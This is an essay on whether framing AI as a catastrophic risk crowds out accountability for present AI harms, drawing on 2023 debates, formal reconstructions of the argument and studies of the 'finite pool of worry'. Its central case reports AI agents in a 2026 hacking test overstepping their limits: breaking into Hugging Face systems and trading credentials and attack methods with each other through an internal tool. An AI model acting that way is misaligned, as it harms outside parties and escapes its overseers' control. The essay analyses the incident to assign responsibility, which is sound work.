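# Does Catastrophic-Risk Framing Crowd Out Operational Accountability for AI Failures?

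## The claim, its history and its terms

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to human existence reduces action on the harms that AI already causes. It became prominent in May 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about human extinction and critics accused them of changing the subject. It returned in 2026 as an argument about accountability, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step) broke into computer systems outside the companies that ran them. Its supporters argue that when people describe such an event as the work of a machine out of control, the company that ran the machine can more easily avoid blame.

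People can describe one such incident, from July 2026, in two ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking ability when hundreds of them got into the production systems of Hugging Face, whose platform millions of software developers use. One description focuses on the agents. Some 1,200 of them used an internal software tool as a message board to trade login credentials and methods of attack, and many then broke into another firm. Described this way, the incident is a step towards humans losing control of AI.

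The other account focuses on OpenAI's staff. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reconstruct it in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, largely from the company's own disclosures. On May 26 an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and shut nothing down. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 another alert showed that an intruder had administrator rights on the internal tool. OpenAI made partial fixes and restarted the test on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 10. The two accounts can agree on every fact but differ on whether an investigator should next ask why the agents behaved as they did or who decided to restart the test.

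### Terms

Catastrophic-risk framing means presenting AI mainly as a possible cause of mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. A safety report that lists extinction as one hazard among twenty does not count, because extinction is not its main focus. An example of the framing is a warning that power-seeking AI systems may one day seize critical infrastructure. In a scholarly review of the assumptions behind such warnings, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note that people who give them discuss AI as a potentially autonomous agent. Extinction framing is the strongest form, in which the stated harm is the end of humanity, as in the statement of May 2023.

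Rogue-agent framing means describing an incident as the act of an AI system that escaped control, even if the harm was trivial. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) challenges a much-repeated story about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. OpenAI published the story in the model's system card, a document that companies issue voluntarily to describe a model's training and failures, but left out the human prompts and interventions. This omission makes the model seem to have acted alone.

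An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, unsafe advice or security breaches. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore a present harm, though some people also see it as a warning of catastrophe. Much of the difficulty in the 2026 debate comes from these two ways of seeing it.

An operational lapse is a specific failure by people or an organisation, such as an ignored alert, excessive access or late disclosure. If Nguyen and colleagues have the record right, the June 27 decision to let the test continue was an operational lapse. Operational accountability means identifying who was responsible for a lapse, making them answer for it and requiring a remedy. An inquiry would do all of this if it named the manager who approved the July 7 restart, obtained that manager's explanation under oath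 and ordered OpenAI to change its rules for shutting down a test. A hearing on whether AI might someday escape human control would not provide any of these forms of accountability.

### The 2023 statement and its first critics

On May 30, 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a 22-word statement that ranked "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The statement did not mention existing harms or immediate risks, but the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the negative impacts that people already felt, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks,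 named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

The complaint about distraction came the same day. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, objected that the statement drew attention to possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. Meyer also thought the statement's brevity suited the executives, because it advertised the power of their technology without committing them to anything. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science, in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Baker's list included exploited labour and the energy and resources that AI consumes.

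Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR after losing her post as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, objected on somewhat different grounds. Speaking in the following days at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, she said it was a mistake to ascribe agency to a tool and called doing so "a diversion tactic" (Ryan-Mosley, 2023, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*). She added that the people who talked this way were the same ones who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner, then director for technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch, asked "Whose extinction?" She said historically marginalised people were already suffering harm, and she found the concern for humanity as a whole "a bit cynical". She was especially worried about companies using chatbots for purposes they weren't designed for, such as mental health therapy.

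In late June the editors of the journal *Nature* took the critics' side. They urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that the philosopher Huw Price quotes in order to rebut it in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The editors likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

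The most detailed early version came in August 2023 from Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They charged that corporate laboratories use weak research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden that summer, which they called toothless. They did not address whether the White House would have obtained anything firmer without the talk of extinction.

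Some critics who distrusted the signatories still wanted to discuss their warning. Amnesty International's *Global: Companies must act now* (2023) pointed out that the people warning about the end of civilisation had built the technology and had the power to make it safe. Amnesty used the extinction warning to demand more of the companies, the opposite of the effect Hanna and Bender feared.

### How the claim changed by 2026

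Over the next two years some critics took a milder position. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts long-term risks as serious and objects only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models need urgent governance. Others kept to the older version. In the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, from spring 2026, critics including Bender held that fear of an apocalypse keeps the public from noticing damage the companies are already doing. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she summed up the companies' message as "look over here" and said they would rather people overlooked environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Technology leaders answered that they were warning of an inevitable future and that safety was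 a priority at every stage.

In November, after the summer's break-ins, Nguyen and colleagues complained that AI companies were calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned", and that much of the public language around the official inquiries was starting to do the same. They saw no evidence that anyone had been unable to control the agents. OpenAI's managers had set the goals and the limits, and OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. Nguyen and colleagues warned that starting an inquiry from the model's behaviour risks "building the company’s defense for it", because it lets the company present the event as novel and unforeseeable.

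In 2023, the charge was roughly that talk of extinction hides bias. By late 2026, it was that talk of rogue AI hides negligence. The 2023 critics compared a speculative future with documented, widespread injuries to workers and minorities, and asked why the speculative future got the headlines. Nguyen and colleagues object instead to how people describe a single event that already has everyone's attention. They argue that these descriptions hide a handful of decisions made on known dates inside one company. The language they object to need not mention extinction.

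The newer charge had forerunners. Before ChatGPT existed, Gebru argued in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that describing AI in human terms lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". She returned to the point eight days before the extinction statement. Pringle's *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’* (2023) reported her argument that treating the software as a thinking being lets its makers blame the tool when they are the problem. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models, likewise traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations". The argument about blame was a minor theme from the start, and the 2026 incidents gave it a specific, dated case.

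### Four things that could be crowded out

Crowding out occurs when a rise in one thing makes another lower than it would otherwise have been. The critics use "distract" to describe at least four such effects, which they seldom separate.

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, as people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The rival hypothesis, affect generalization, is that worry about one threat spreads to others.

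Attention, the subject of Meyer's complaint, is what people and news organisations spend their time on, whether or not it frightens them. The corresponding idea here is a finite pool of attention. Issue competition is the process by which topics displace one another in the news or among the public's priorities.

Blame is a judgement about who is responsible for a harm. Gebru's remarks about tools and their makers concern blame, as does Nguyen and colleagues' entire argument. Official action covers government laws, investigations, penalties and budgets. Hanna and Bender were writing about regulators, so their claim concerns official action, though the effect they describe occurs through attention.

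Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the rest. In the best-known test so far, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk made people less concerned about immediate harms. This result is only about concern, which may persist even if, for example, a newspaper moves its only reporter on biased hiring software to another beat. The experiments also showed each group a single kind of headline, so they did not test a competing-risk framing, a message that mentions a second risk beside the first or sets the two against each other.

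The Hugging Face case shows that the other three (attention, blame and action) are distinct. It drew a lot of attention, and by November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Someone who counted headlines and subpoenas would find nothing crowded out. Nguyen and colleagues could accept that count and still hold that the inquiries might end up blaming the machine. Blame and action can also occur separately. The public may hold a company fully responsible while the legislature passes nothing, and a regulator can fine a company over a lapse that hardly anyone has heard of.

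All four require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which is difficult to make. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* contains an early and explicit claim of crowding out by the pause letter of March 2023. It offers as evidence two Canadian letters, one from artists and one from civil liberties groups, that got less notice. But those letters might have got little notice in any month, so showing crowding out would require some reason to think they would have done better without the pause letter. The same difficulty applies to the other side, since coverage of present harms can grow from year to year and still be smaller than it would have been without catastrophic-risk framing.

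### The critics' case and the reply

Critics argue that time and money for dealing with AI are limited, and that the companies that would bear the cost of rules on present harms benefit when discussion shifts to the far future. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) questions the signatories' sincerity, arguing that executives who really believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company would make its product sound frightening because fear is good advertising.

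Defenders of the statement reply that society doesn't have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophes. Hendrycks told PBS that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products and also start addressing the catastrophes that might follow. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped with the statement, reported in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that distraction was the most common objection to it. They called the choice a false dichotomy because both kinds of risk share root causes. Some people outside the companies also rejected the choice. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that a working group including Alondra Nelson, a former Biden adviser, believed present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Gebru and Nelson had just signed the same statement on AI harms.

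Price grants that time and money are finite and that people must choose, but argues that this is a reason to handle the two kinds of risk together. He adds a principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Brookings' 2025 *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* starts from the same scarcity but recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while still learning to understand the existential one. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had signed the 2023 statement, whether it might draw attention away from the climate cause. McKibben answered that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was always hopeful that the world might address one of these challenges in time.

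All of these replies address the 2023 version of the charge, in which two subjects compete for the same people's time. Defenders need a different argument against the 2026 version, in which the dispute is over who is accountable for a single incident. The obvious one is that an investigator can study why the agents behaved as they did and also find out who restarted the test on July 7.

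## The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two of an interview or opinion piece, so it is hard to test. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it as a formal argument with two premises. They worked from popular versions, including the *Nature* editorial and Gebru and Kaltheuner's remarks at RightsCon, and do not attribute the result to any one critic. They use "existential risk" to mean mainly human extinction.

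The first premise is that discussion of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at systems that may exist one day. The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. It follows that discussion of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

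As written, the first premise is stronger than a critic needs. It joins four claims and fails if any one of them is false. But a critic who believed only that executives had used the warnings to fend off regulation would still have a distraction argument. It is fairer to treat each claimed effect as a separate route to distraction, as Swoboda and colleagues do in practice. They ask whether each effect exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

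### The four effects

Investment certainly rose. The Stanford AI Index for 2024, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, put funding for generative AI at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. They find no evidence that talk of extinction drove the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush of development that followed made people worry more about extinction. They add that some warnings, such as those about terrorists using language models to design biological weapons, do not present AI as all-powerful, and that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. ChatGPT probably does explain most of the rise, but talk of extinction could still have made the smaller contribution that the *Nature* editors had in mind, by convincing investors that a technology powerful enough to end the world must be worth owning.

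Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that executives are prominent among those warning of catastrophic risk, but point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. They also doubt that the warnings gave executives their influence, because tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates for decades by playing risks down. They concede that lobbying for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but note that companies in most industries lobby for it.

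Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, draws the opposite lesson from tobacco. His version of the argument is much harsher than the one AlgorithmWatch, where he is head of journalism, published seven months earlier. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear companies always played down the danger of a disaster. He argues that AI executives are the first to advertise such a danger, and that by doing so they make current harm look small and present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

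The tobacco history shows that executives can dominate a debate without talking about extinction, but it leaves open whether AI executives gained something extra from such talk. Kayser-Bril also reports that in March 2026 experts for Meta and YouTube were still using the tobacco industry's old defence, arguing in court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. So technology companies can ask for more research on one harm while warning loudly of another.

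Swoboda and colleagues have the least evidence on the question that matters most for accountability, which is whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They offer two episodes from 2024. In February Google took a Gemini feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "unacceptable". Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies care about present harms that hurt their brands. In July the press reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI was trying to restrict discussion of all harms, and so was not using one kind to hide another.

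Neither inference is strong. Pichai was responding to a scandal that was already in the news and could hardly have changed the subject. A company can also silence its staff about specific failures while its chief executive talks freely about the distant future. The two practices would complement each other, since the agreements would keep investigators from getting the details they need. Swoboda and colleagues accept that corporate talk could cause some distraction if it were very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist and explicitly played down current harms. They think a company would be unwise to try this, because frightened policymakers tend to regulate sooner. That is a fair argument against a deliberate plot, but people can be distracted without anyone planning it.

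Swoboda and colleagues note that politicians in California and Washington produced laws and orders on present harms when warnings of catastrophic risk were most prominent, and that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. They accept that a law could distract from present harms if it placed duties on companies only once their systems reached some future level of ability, but they see little sign of politicians taking that approach.

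Kayser-Bril describes a European sequence alongside the American one. Official documents on AI risk from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his claim, but he also says that the act threatened the companies' profits, which would have given them reason enough to lobby against it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

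### From effects to distraction

Even if all four effects were real, they would be a distraction only if they drew attention or resources away from present harms. That depends on whether attention and resources are fixed. An opinion piece in Undark argues that in practice they are, and suggests that the signatories of the 2023 statement partly admitted this by choosing the word "priority".

Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum. They cite a 2023 review by the blogger Erich Grunewald, whose trend data suggest that interest in present harms held steady or grew as the warnings spread. They also reason that anyone who takes extinction seriously has to consider many ways it might happen, and so ends up looking at a wide range of problems. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudiced and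 toxic material from a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". This judgement concerns the evidence critics have produced so far, and is weaker than a finding that no distraction occurs. It is also dated, because the newest sources in their preprint are from September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. The affiliation is stated on the first page and does not make any of the reasoning wrong. It matters most where the case rests on a few chosen examples, as with Pichai and the whistleblowers, because a researcher with other sympathies might have chosen differently.

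For the 2026 debate there is a bigger gap, because all four effects concern money, attention or legislation and none concerns blame.

### Rivals or complements

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wrote one version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed. *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024) lists distraction first in a series of posts on the harms of trying to reduce existential risk, ahead of surveillance, delayed technology and inequality, though Thorstad accepts that these efforts also have important benefits. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize his case, companies use existential risk to look safety-minded, which relieves the pressure on them to fix the harm they are doing now, and politicians use it to draw attention away from their own failures.

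In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad described a mechanism that is not among the four listed. He said that people worried about extinction have captured the term "AI safety", so a foundation that decides to support AI safety ends up paying for research on extinction. People who work on military uses of AI, or on the theft of information by foreign governments, then find it harder to get money and attention. To anyone who doubts the extinction risk, AI safety appears to be funded while the safety problems that need money don't get it.

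This claim is more precise than the ones most critics make, and grant records could test it. But Thorstad's clearest example is of money moving away from global health. He says that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more towards AI safety and away from programmes that save a life for about $5,000. If he is right, the extinction argument diverted money from global health, but this doesn't show whether it also diverted any from people harmed by biased software. He disclosed in the same interview that effective altruists had largely funded his earlier research post and that he holds a grant from a fund backed by Silicon Valley money, so he is at least arguing against his funders' priorities.

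Price replies to the *Nature* editors with an argument about the burden of proof, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors accept a great many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In each case, the side that risks the worse mistake has more to prove. Wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly studying one, so in Price's view anyone who wants to set the risk aside must meet a very high standard of proof, and he calls the editors' dismissal "little short of reckless". He anticipates the objection that this reasoning would oblige people to heed any story, however unlikely, if its ending were terrible enough. He answers that people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

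Price's reasoning is a good answer to the editors' advice that people should stop talking about doomsday, but it doesn't address their factual claim. Someone could accept all of it, find that the talk did hurt the victims of present harms, and still conclude that the talk was justified.

His main example bears more directly on accountability. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied seals for the booster rockets, had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours for a delay. The managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The warning of catastrophe made the operational lapse easier to see, because it left a dated record of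 what the managers knew. But Boisjoly was warning about a specific part on a specific launch, whereas a later investigator could not tell whom to question from a warning that AI may some day escape human control.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Price and holds that claims of distraction are generally false. He argues that explaining one danger of a technology does not normally make its other dangers seem smaller and more often makes them seem larger, so worries about AI usually reinforce each other. He allows for exceptions, since politicians can focus on only so much, a fixed budget for prevention forces a choice, and opponents who hear five arguments may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. He also contends that concern about AI ethics has damaged the effort to prevent extinction by turning the Trump administration against the word "safety". That example weakens his general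 rule, because if concern about AI ethics can set back work on extinction risk in Washington, concern about extinction could also set back work on AI ethics.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument and later rejected it. Techdirt quoted him responding to the 2023 pause letter by saying that people had repeatedly used such claims to divert attention from present harms. In 2025 he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the work of the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thought that distraction had occurred in neither. In his view, people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

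The same remedy can sometimes address both present harms and catastrophic risk. An essay in TIME recommends that independent auditors examine AI laboratories, since audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a system that was subverting human control. An auditor can look for both because much of the evidence is the same. But investigators of a single break-in have a deadline and a short list of witnesses. They have to decide whether to hear first from the researchers who study the agents' behaviour or from the managers who restarted the test, and they may run out of time before they reach the other group.

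### The argument as a causal chain

Critics now fear losing remedies for particular failures, and the four effects do not extend that far. Restated for accountability, the argument is that as catastrophic-risk framing spreads, attention moves away from operational lapses, so the lapses get less scrutiny and, as a result, fewer remedies follow. Evidence against any of these steps could undermine the argument.

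The claim that catastrophic-risk framing spreads would fail if a count of news stories, hearings and official letters showed that the framing had stayed rare. The claim would also fail, for practical purposes, if the framing were common among commentators but rare among the reporters and officials who investigate incidents.

A researcher could try to refute the claim that catastrophic-risk framing draws attention away from operational lapses by comparing coverage of similar incidents. If stories that dwelt on catastrophe gave as much space to what the staff did, and when, as stories that never mentioned catastrophe, the framing would not have reduced coverage of the lapses.

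The distraction argument assumes that press coverage affects what investigators ask for. If they demanded the same logs, messages and testimony however the press described an event, a shift in public attention would not matter much. This assumption looks vulnerable, because a regulator with its own staff and subpoena power can pursue a lapse that never made the news. It is more plausible for legislators, who depend on public interest to get a hearing scheduled.

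The last claim, that weaker scrutiny means fewer remedies, would be false if fines, orders and changes of procedure were as common after a cursory inquiry as after a thorough one. This might happen if companies fixed embarrassing faults without being told to. The claim could also be false if regulators had no legal power to order remedies, because even a thorough inquiry would then achieve nothing, however the incident had been described.

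The argument depends on all four claims, so each needs strong support. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent confident of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The effect may also weaken from one step to the next, so that a large change in how people talk about AI produces a small change in what regulators do.

Nguyen and colleagues fear that rogue-agent framing could reduce scrutiny directly, without shifting attention at all. Refuting that version of the argument would require evidence from the inquiries themselves that investigators who had heard about a rogue agent asked about the July 7 restart as readily as those who had heard about a careless company.

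### Share, volume and the missing comparison

Attention is the easiest part of the chain to count, but the counts are easy to misread. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories about the dangers of AI in one year, 80 on present harms and 20 on catastrophe. Two years later they run 300, with 120 on present harms and 180 on catastrophe. The share of stories on present harms has halved, from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, while their number has risen by half, from 80 to 120. Critics of catastrophic-risk framing could accurately cite the fall in share, and its defenders the rise in number.

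Which figure matters depends on whose attention is limited. Someone who reads ten of these stories a month, picked roughly at random, would see the number on present harms fall from eight to four. A regulator's staff who read everything would have 50% more stories on present harms to work from.

Neither figure shows crowding out, because both compare the later year with the earlier one, not with what the later year would have been without the stories about catastrophe. If the spread of AI through offices and schools would have produced 150 stories on present harms without the talk of catastrophe, then that talk crowded out 30 of them, even though the total rose to 120. If there would have been only 90, the talk led to 30 extra stories, perhaps because editors who had hired a reporter to cover catastrophic AI risk also assigned that reporter stories on present harms. If there would have been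 120, the talk had no effect, and the share fell only because newspapers printed more stories of another kind.

Nobody can observe a 2023 in which the signatories kept quiet. Hoes and Gilardi could test for changes in concern because their experiment had a control group. Researchers studying newspapers and parliaments have no such group and have to approximate one, for instance by comparing countries or news outlets that took up the framing at different times.

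The missing comparison is as much a problem for Swoboda and colleagues as for the critics. They argue that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT would have drawn attention to deepfakes, bias and fraud even if no one had mentioned extinction. They observe that interest in present harms held steady or grew, which is what we would expect if the warnings had crowded out none of that interest, but it could also have happened if they had crowded out a good deal of it.

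## Worry: whether concern about one threat lowers concern about others

If each person has a fixed amount of worry, someone newly frightened of human extinction will have less left for fraud or biased software. The distraction argument, when applied to worry, depends on some such limit. Psychologists have looked for one for two decades, mostly by studying whether people worry less about climate change when a recession, pandemic or war begins.

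### Two hypotheses

The finite pool of worry hypothesis rests on the idea that people's emotional resources are limited. The psychologist Elke Weber gave it its best-known form. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006), she traced it to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. They had studied the narrower question of whether people prefer emotionally powerful events to come together or spread out over time. They proposed that people spread such events out because their capacity to cope is limited but renews itself. Such a capacity might limit how much bad news someone can absorb in a week without limiting how many things they worry about over a year.

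While trying to explain why global warming did not frighten people more, Weber warned that campaigners who made it more vivid might reduce concern about other dangers. She advised them to consider all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind. This is the distraction argument, applied to climate change 17 years before the extinction statement. Her example, for which she gave no survey figures, was the United States after September 11, 2001, when growing concern about terrorism seemed to reduce concern about the environment and civil liberties.

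Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, trace the rival hypothesis, affect generalization, to a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, which showed that the perceived risk of one threat can carry over to others. Ekinci and Van Lange describe the effect as extending to all other threats, while Marasco et al. (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, predict it only for related threats, on the theory that worry spreads between things people associate with each other.

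A survey that asks the same people about climate change before and after a pandemic begins could help test whether concern about one threat lowers concern about another. If people have a limited capacity for worry, their worry about the climate should fall, especially among those most frightened by the virus. If worry spreads from one threat to another, it should rise, again most among that group. Comparing more and less frightened people is more informative than looking at the national average, because many things besides a virus can change that average within a year.

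### Fourteen farmers

Weber relied on an experiment with 14 participants, described in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004). In September 2002, the researchers gave farmers from the Argentine Pampas a description of some farmland and asked what they would plant there. The farmers also rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies such as seed and fertiliser, and the price of crops at harvest. They then received a forecast of a very dry spring and repeated both tasks.

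The forecast raised the 14 farmers' average worry about the climate from 7.5 to 8.4. Their worry about politics fell from 8.6 to 8.1, although nothing about politics had changed. Chance alone could produce a fall that large almost one time in ten. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because in a group this small it would have to reach about 0.53 in either direction.

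Worry about the cost of supplies rose from 4.7 to 6.5, a bigger change than either of the others, and Weber left it out when she summarised the experiment two years later. The sum of the farmers' four average worry scores rose from 28.9 before the forecast to 31.3 after it, whereas a strictly fixed pool of worry would have kept the total constant. The rise in worry about supplies looks more like affect generalization, though a dry spring may also have given the farmers practical reasons to think about costs.

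Every farmer did the exercise first without the forecast and then with it. Ekinci and Van Lange call the first round a control condition, but nobody repeated the exercise without seeing the forecast, so the half-point fall in worry about politics might have come from answering the same question twice.

### Recessions and an earthquake

The same pattern seemed to appear in whole populations around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Lorraine Whitmarsh found that people saw climate change as much less severe in 2008 than in 2003, and attributed the drop to the approaching crisis. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal reported in 2012 that short-term economic concerns, especially about unemployment, strongly reduced concern about the climate. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009.

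The timing fits, but it also fits other explanations. The British economy was growing for most of the years between Whitmarsh's two dates. Ekinci and Van Lange note that the American fall could reflect changing signals from politicians. People who fear for their jobs also have a motive to play down a problem whose remedies cost money. Whitmarsh found that the decline in concern took the form of doubt about whether climate change was real or severe. Such a motive would produce that doubt, whereas merely running out of worry would give people no reason to start doubting the science.

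Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues studied public anxiety in Japan after the earthquake and nuclear disaster of March 2011. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that they found greater concern about some threats went with less concern about others. Weber's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it could also arise without any limit on worry, because someone who has just watched a nuclear plant fail may rate an everyday hazard as mild by comparison.

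### The pandemic

COVID-19 offered a better test. It arrived suddenly, it worried almost everyone, and some researchers had questioned large panels of people shortly beforehand.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed a British panel of 2,777 people in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19, though the two were almost level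 when the question was about the United Kingdom alone.

The team also searched almost 124 million British tweets for the word "climate". It appeared in 0.145 per cent of them in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064 per cent over the next six months. The word "covid" appeared in only about 1.5 per cent, so extra tweets about the pandemic could not by themselves have halved the climate share. People tweeted about the climate much less but considered it about as serious as before.

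Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the recession studies. This would reconcile their result with the earlier ones, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a fall in concern would support it and the lack of a fall would not count against it. They also considered whether the school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, which happened between the two surveys, might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. They found no link between having heard of such events and a change in how serious people thought climate change was. However, their questions were about beliefs, and they recommended that later studies ask more directly about feelings.

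Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, analysed answers about worry from 7,998 people in a Norwegian panel in January 2020, before Norway had detected the virus, and in January 2021. Worry about climate change fell by a small but significant amount, particularly among people born before 1980. On its own, this fall would support the idea of a finite pool of worry, but it was unrelated to how much people worried that they or their families would catch the virus. Fear of infection therefore does not seem to have caused the fall, though another pandemic worry, such as losing a job, might have.

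Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that concern about climate change rose strongly across 28 European countries between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021. Fear of COVID-19 was associated with more worry about the climate. However, the upward trend began long before the pandemic, and concern might have risen faster without the virus. If so, the pandemic crowded out some worry about the climate even though that worry grew overall.

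The best contrary evidence comes from Nanjing, China. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, surveyed residents in 2018–2019 and again in 2022, and found that residents saw air pollution as significantly less risky in 2022. The air had become cleaner, and residents had more trust in the government's ability to control pollution, but in the statistical models neither change explained the drop in perceived risk. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pandemic directly reduced concern about pollution. However, the two surveys questioned different people, the first face to face and the second online, and people often answer differently without an interviewer. Liu and colleagues checked for this as well as they could and still advise against reading the result as cause and effect.

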